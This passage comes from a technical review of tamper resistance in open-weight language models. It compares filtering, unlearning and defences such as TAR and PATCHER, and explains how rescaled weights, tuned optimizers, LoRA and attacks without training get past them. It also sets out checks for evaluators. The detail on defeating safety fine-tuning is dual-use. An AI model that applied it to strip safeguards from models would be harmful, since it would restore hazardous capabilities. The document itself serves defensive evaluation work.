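Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one and did worse on held-out questions. Rescaling removed the difference on the training questions and more than half of the difference on the held-out ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although its knowledge of biology hadn't changed. The paper's introduction concludes that O'Brien and colleagues' results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". The discussion is more cautious and says that the findings limit what information removal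 can guarantee but don't settle whether filtering is useful.

The last row supports the cautious version because it shows that a model can train slowly for 293 steps and still have all its knowledge. A short attack with fixed settings therefore can't show whether slow training comes from missing knowledge or an awkward scale.

The stronger claim needs more evidence. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but only slowed down the unfiltered one. A fair comparison would give each model its best rescaling, because a capable attacker would use it. If rescaling by a factor of 8 also speeds up the unfiltered model, some of the original gap may return.

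The accuracies are also hard to interpret. The 69.3% was measured on questions the model had just trained on, so it may partly reflect memorised answers. The six-point gap on held-out questions is a difference of six questions out of 100. Across the three seeds, the standard deviation was 5.0 points for the rescaled filtered model and 2.2 for the unfiltered one. Three seeds and 100 questions are too little data to tell whether a gap remains.

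The filtered model could have scored 54.0% on the held-out questions without learning biology. The three language models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% on WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions. Those models were much larger, but training on more than a thousand questions could teach a smaller model to guess in the same way. Scoring the rescaled model only on questions that are hard to guess would help to show whether it learned biology.

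The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and used different data. Rescaling by a factor of 8 makes plain gradient descent train the key weights 64 times faster and the query weights 64 times more slowly, so the filtered model may have needed larger steps in part of the network. That would fit the earlier results with a higher learning rate and with averaged gradients. But it would explain only why this short attack was slow, and nobody has published a rescaled version of the 10,000-step attack.

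The theory also defines information narrowly, as how far the weights depend on one particular sample of hazardous text. A model that learned the same facts from a virology textbook would have zero mutual information with that sample if the sample and the textbook were independent. Zero mutual information therefore doesn't mean that a model knows nothing about the subject. It doesn't exactly describe a filtered model either, because real web pages on the same subject repeat each other and so are not independent.

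Rosati and colleagues' experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small model, includes the control that most of these studies lack. They taught the model to tell two kinds of news story apart, then removed that ability by pushing its activations towards those for other stories. They measured how many updates it took to reach 75% accuracy with a low loss.

| Starting model | Updates to recover |
|---|---|
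| Never taught the task | 75 |
| Taught, then scrubbed (average of three seeds) | 252 |
| Taught, then scrubbed (one seed) | 280 |
| The same one-seed model, rescaled by a factor of 32 | 25 |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |

The scrubbed model took more than three times as long to relearn the task as an untaught model took to learn it. Missing knowledge can't explain the extra time, since the untaught model lacked the knowledge too. Rescaling the weights cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25 without changing any output, so most of the delay in that run came from how the weights were scaled.

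This result comes from one seed on a tiny model, though, and the attacker could choose from only three learning rates. The highest worked best both before and after rescaling, so an even higher one might have needed fewer than 280 updates. The untaught model was also only 34% accurate on the other news stories, compared with 96% for the scrubbed model, so the two differed in more than their knowledge of the task.

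### Distance in weight space

If information doesn't predict recovery time, some property of the weights might. Siddiqui and colleagues found two that predicted how well their unlearned image classifiers resisted relearning. One is the ordinary distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between them:

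$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The two models are connected if the loss stays low along the whole line between them, which means the unlearned model is still in the same low-loss region as the original. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates them. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design unlearning methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

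The findings make sense for ordinary unlearning, where a small change to the weights probably leaves most of the old structure in place. But neither property guarantees slow recovery, because rescaling changes both. For example, multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 moves them far from the originals. Halfway between the two models, the query weights are 4.5 times their original size and the key weights 0.5625 times, so the attention scores, which depend on the product, are about 2.5 times too large. The loss could easily rise at that point, so there would seem to be a barrier between the models even though they compute the same function. A defender who trained a model only to be far from the original could end up with this kind of distance, which an attacker can easily undo.

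*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly aims to slow relearning. The method repeatedly mixes the model's weights with random ones so that they resemble those of an untrained network. Untrained weights typically have a higher condition number, which should delay relearning. The mixing probably both overwrites what the model knew and leaves the weights badly scaled. An attacker can try to correct the scaling with a better optimizer, but no optimizer can restore information that the noise has destroyed. Finding out how much of the delay remains with a better optimizer would require attacking the model with several optimizers and comparing it with a model that never learned the material.

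### Two separate properties

A model can lack an ability and still learn it quickly, or train slowly even though it has kept its knowledge. The BERT model that was never taught the ability learned it in 75 updates. The rescaled unfiltered model kept its knowledge but trained more slowly than the filtered one.

If the weights contain nothing about a fact, and the model can't work it out from what it does know, the attacker has to supply it in the training data, whatever the learning rate or rescaling. Removing information therefore sets a minimum on what that data must contain, while the number of updates depends on how efficiently the optimizer uses the data. In the one-weight example, the attacker has to supply only the answer to one yes-or-no question, which takes one example. For a subject made up of thousands of unrelated facts, the attacker needs text that covers them, and would then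 probably need many updates as well.

Filtering has an advantage over a defence that only disrupts training, because an attacker needs hazardous text to restore the filtered knowledge but needs little or none after getting past the disruption. This doesn't help against someone who already has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about hazardous biology, and the models answered well without any fine-tuning. Adding circuit breaking prevented this unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

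## How to test which kind of resistance a defence has

An evaluator can tell absence, divergence, a stall and deliberate collapse apart with several checks, each of which answers a narrow question.

| Check | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each attack with several random seeds | Does the attack succeed on some runs and fail on others? | Whether other settings would succeed more often |
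| Tune the learning rate, schedule and optimizer separately for the defended model | Does the resistance depend on the attacker's settings? | Whether a setting outside the search would work |
| Record the loss and gradient size from the first step | Does a failed run diverge, stall or learn slowly? | Whether the model still has the ability |
| Train for longer | Does the defence only delay the attacker? | Whether the extra training restored an old ability or taught a new one |
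| Attack a similar model that never learned the material | Is recovery faster than learning from nothing? | How much other differences between the two models matter |
| Measure general capability throughout the attack | Does the attacker end up with a useful model? | Damage to skills that the test doesn't cover |
| Attack without any training | Can an attacker reach the ability in the released model? | Whether the ability is absent, if the attack fails |

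### Running the checks

Changing the seed alone was enough to turn failed attacks on TAR into successful ones. Qi and colleagues used five seeds per attack, which can expose an attack that often succeeds but can't rule out one that sometimes does. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.2$ of success, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who sees five failures in five runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that $p$ is below 0.45. Twenty failures in a row would lower that limit to 0.14.

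A sweep over learning rates should include one that is too high for the defended model and one that is too low. If the best result comes from the edge of the range, the evaluator needs to extend the range. Rates that suit the undefended model are a poor guide, because the defence may have changed the curvature of the loss. The evaluator should still run the same attacks on the undefended model, since an attack that also fails there is no evidence for the defence.

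The evaluator should measure loss on hazardous text outside the attacker's training set, because a model can memorise a small set without learning the subject. This loss rises above its starting value and stays there in a diverging run, but barely moves in a stalled one. Gradient size is harder to interpret on its own, because rescaling the query and key weights changes it without changing any output. The evaluator can avoid this problem by also measuring how much each update changes the model's predictions.

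Comparing the defended model with one that never learned the material takes the most work, because someone has to train the second model and the evaluator should tune the attack separately for each. Fine-tuning on unrelated data takes less work, but it can only provide evidence against a claim that the defence removed the capability.

### Why the worst case matters more than the average

TAR's designers first reported an average over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these used the same method, fine-tuning on one biology dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules and batch sizes. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and both succeeded.

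If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% on WMDP-Bio and two restore it to 70%, the average is 28.2%, which looks close to guessing even though an attacker needs only one attack that works. The average also depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator included. Adding another 28 failed variants would lower it to 26.6% without making the model any safer.

The average still helps estimate how much searching an attacker would have to do. It also matters for people who remove safeguards by accident, since they don't look for the best attack. But an evaluator who reports an average should give similar attacks less weight, so that twenty versions of one method don't count as twenty independent tests.

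The worst-case result is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is usually a little too high, and the error grows with the number of runs. Repeating the most successful attack with new seeds and scoring it on new questions corrects for this.

No evaluator can test every attack, so a claim of resistance needs a stated limit. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar claim about a model by stating which attack methods, how much compute and how many attempts the tests covered.

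### Training for longer

Carlini and colleagues, whom Zloczower and colleagues cite, recommend testing defences of image classifiers by checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not make the attack more successful. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Zloczower and colleagues applied this check to fine-tuning. They took four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters and built six defended versions of each:

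- Vaccine, VAA and a modified unlearning method train the model to stay safe under small changes to its activations or weights.
- Booster limits how much one simulated harmful step can improve the model's harmful answers.
- CTRAP and SDD aim to make the model useless after harmful fine-tuning.

Each defended model was attacked at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes through the data (3,375 updates).

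In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. The smallest rises are hardly a success for the attacker, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count of 72. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness had already risen during the first pass, over the same range of training text as in the undefended model, so many of these defences caused little delay.

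The models often remained useful after the attack. For Llama 2 with Vaccine at the highest rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while general capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. Exceptions included Qwen3 with VAA, which lost much of its capability, and Zephyr with CTRAP, which lost less.

VAA on Zephyr was the only combination that kept harmfulness low at every learning rate, with a maximum of 0.069. That model had lost about a third of its capability before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Its score fell to 0.378 during the attack at the highest learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether harmfulness would have stayed low beyond three passes.

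The study provides little evidence about optimizer-specific resistance. Every run started with 337 steps of warmup and capped the size of the gradients, so a defence that depended on very large updates in the first few steps would probably have failed from the start. The long warmup also means the early measurements don't show how quickly an attack could succeed, since an attacker with a budget of 100 steps would raise the learning rate much sooner. Each run used a single seed, and the study did not include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise.

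### Two standard tests

*TamperBench* tunes the attack to each model. It covers 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, and nine kinds of attack. For each combination of model and attack, software searches for the best attack settings over 40 trials. The benchmark reports the most harmful result among trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select settings that ruin the model. For example, full fine-tuning with the settings that gave the most harmful result lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

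For every model, at least one attack stayed within the 10% limit and raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The released TAR model did slightly better than the undefended one, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower. However, its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit compares each model with its own score before the attack, so it doesn't penalize a defence for damage done before release.

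The same study retrained seven defences on three models each. With TAR, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not change on the other two. With four other defences, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These experiments cover refusals only, so they don't test whether a defence removed knowledge.

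MMLU-Pro scores can also miss damage to other skills. When they fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using a fall in MMLU-Pro as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often those skills decline while MMLU-Pro scores stay steady.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the whole course of an attack instead of its endpoint. At each checkpoint $t$ they multiply safety $S(t)$, the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, by capability $C(t)$, its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add up the product over the $T$ steps of the attack:

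$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The result, called the tamper resistance integral, is on a scale from 0 to 1. Among eleven models, TAR scored lowest at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161), while Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence, scored highest at 0.358.

TAR ranks low because its capability collapsed, averaging 0.144 over the attack. Its safety averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only 8.3% of the biology questions correctly. That is far below what guessing would score, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its high safety score is therefore not evidence that the knowledge was missing.

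The formula can also give a defence a higher score when an attack succeeds than when it fails. If an attacker fully restores a model to 70% on WMDP-Bio and keeps its capability at 0.65, the score is $0.30 \times 0.65 = 0.195$. A collapsed model with TAR's averages scores only about 0.13, even though it is useless to the attacker. Low capability hurts honest users before an attack, but afterwards it mostly hurts the attacker. The formula would penalise a defence meant to destroy the model for doing so, so evaluators should report safety and capability separately.

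Dahlgren and Muhamed did not tune the attacks to each defence. They varied the training text but always used AdamW for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, one of the two rates that TAR's designers had simulated. Changing the batch size for one undefended model changed its score by 0.022. That is more than four times the gap between that model and the best of the three defended ones, so the ranking is weak evidence that any of these defences helped.

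### A defence tested under changed settings

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which protects refusals and has survived more changes of settings than most defences. Like TAR, it treats a simulated attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change $\delta$. It then trains the original weights $\theta$ for 1,000 steps to minimize

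$$\alpha\, L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. This teaches the model to refuse both before and after the simulated attack. The cycle repeats 15 times. Using the same displacement for 1,000 steps makes long simulated attacks affordable, whereas TAR runs new ones for every update.

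The attack in the main test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table compares PATCHER with ordinary training on the same safe answers. It gives the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled after the attack, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
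| Default, learning rate 0.00001 | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Warmup of 20 steps | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| Gradually falling learning rate | 39.8 | 28.0 |
| Batch size doubled to 8 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate 0.00001 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
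| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate 0.00005 | 67.5 | 61.0 |

PATCHER did better in every row, and the warmup that defeated TAR barely affected it. The attacked model also learned to solve mathematics problems, reaching 29.6% accuracy after the default attack. A diverged run could not have learned this, so PATCHER's resistance doesn't come from breaking training in general.

Most of the benefit depends on the learning rate. PATCHER reduces harmful answers by 59% under the default attack, which uses the same learning rate and batch size as the simulated attacks, but by only 22% at twice that rate. The paper acknowledges that PATCHER "remains vulnerable at certain finetuning learning rate and optimizers" and suggests simulating a wider range of both. Two of the rows, Muon and LoRA at the lower rate, are nearly uninformative because the attack hardly worked on the ordinary model either.

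The tests of PATCHER included three sources of harmful data and models of four and eight billion parameters. On the eight-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell from 76.8% to 46.0%. But the tests of changed settings used the smallest model, mostly changed one setting at a time, and included no learning rate below the default in ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike the main results, the results of these tests don't include the spread between seeds. In some attacks with a different loss function, PATCHER did slightly worse than ordinary safety training.

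The paper's theory explains why longer simulations should help. The defender wants the gradient for an attack of $T_{\mathrm{test}}$ steps but computes one from a simulation of $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ steps. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and a simulation no longer than the attack, the relative error in that gradient is at most about

$$\eta\big(M_- T_{\mathrm{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\mathrm{test}} - T_{\mathrm{train}})\big)$$

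Here $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term disappears if the simulation is as long as the attack, but the first remains because the method ignores how the starting weights affect the path of the attack. The result assumes that the simulation and the attack both use plain gradient descent on the same data with the same learning rate, so it guarantees nothing if the attacker changes those settings. In the experiments, lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps helped considerably, and further increases helped less.

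### Attacks that need no training

Resistance to fine-tuning is no evidence of resistance to attacks that don't train the model. Kuo and colleagues report that two such attacks raised success rates against SEAM and TAR from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

SEAM fared worse than TAR. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks on SEAM reached success rates between 73% and 96% across three sets of requests. The highest rate against TAR was 62% in the paper's main comparison and 77% in a second set of results for the same model and attack. One TAR result started at 29%, so not every starting rate was below 10%. Some of the rates favour the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. With only ten variants, chosen in advance on separate requests, the attacker still achieved on average 85% of the full success rate.

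*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds large increases in harmful answers from three open-weight models, one of them with a self-destructive safeguard. It recommends that developers test prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing a model. A successful attack without training also helps show whether the capability remains, because the attacker has supplied no new knowledge. For a hazardous subject, though, the evaluator still has to check that the answers are correct, since a model can comply with a request without being able to answer it correctly.

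### Reading a table of results

The following results are invented. Three defended models, A, B and C, all score about 25% on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge before the attack. The evaluator compares them with a model that went through ordinary unlearning and a similar model that never learned the material. The standard attack lasts 500 updates. The evaluator measures all losses on hazardous text outside the training set, and they start at 2.9.

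| Model | Highest loss | Final loss | Hazard test (%) | General test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 2.9 | 1.9 | 64 | 61 |
| Never learned | 2.9 | 2.4 | 33 | 61 |
| A | 11.2 | 9.8 | 25 | 26 |
| B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 25 | 61 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.4 | 32 | 60 |

The losses suggest that the hazard test alone gives the wrong ranking, with A and B as the best defended and C as the worst. A's loss jumped and stayed high, and its general score fell almost to the level of guessing, so its training diverged. B's loss never moved and its general ability survived, so its training stalled. C learned normally, at about the same speed as the model that had never seen the material.

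The evaluator then searches for the best learning rate, schedule and optimizer for each model separately, and repeats the best attack with five seeds. This table gives the median number of updates needed to reach 60% on the hazard test, and the general score at that point.

| Model | Best setting found | Updates to 60% | General test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | Standard | 40 | 61 |
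| Never learned | Slightly higher learning rate | 2,600 | 60 |
| A | Lower learning rate with warmup | 60 | 60 |
| B | Much higher learning rate | 50 | 61 |
| C | Slightly higher learning rate | 2,500 | 59 |

A and B recover in a small fraction of the time that the never-trained model needs, so both had kept most of the ability and their resistance was optimizer-specific. C takes almost as long as the never-trained model even with the best settings the search found, which is good evidence that the ability was absent. C may still have kept the ability, though, if the search missed a setting that would bring it back quickly.

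Different results would change the diagnosis. If A had needed 2,500 updates at its best setting, the first attack would still have diverged, but the ability would probably have been missing as well. If A's general score had still collapsed at even the smallest learning rates, the likely cause would be a deliberate link between harmful and useful abilities instead of oversized steps. If B had never reached 60% at any setting, the evaluator could not have told from the score alone whether training had stalled severely or the ability was missing. The loss on the attacker's text would help, because it should still fall gradually if the model merely lacks the knowledge.
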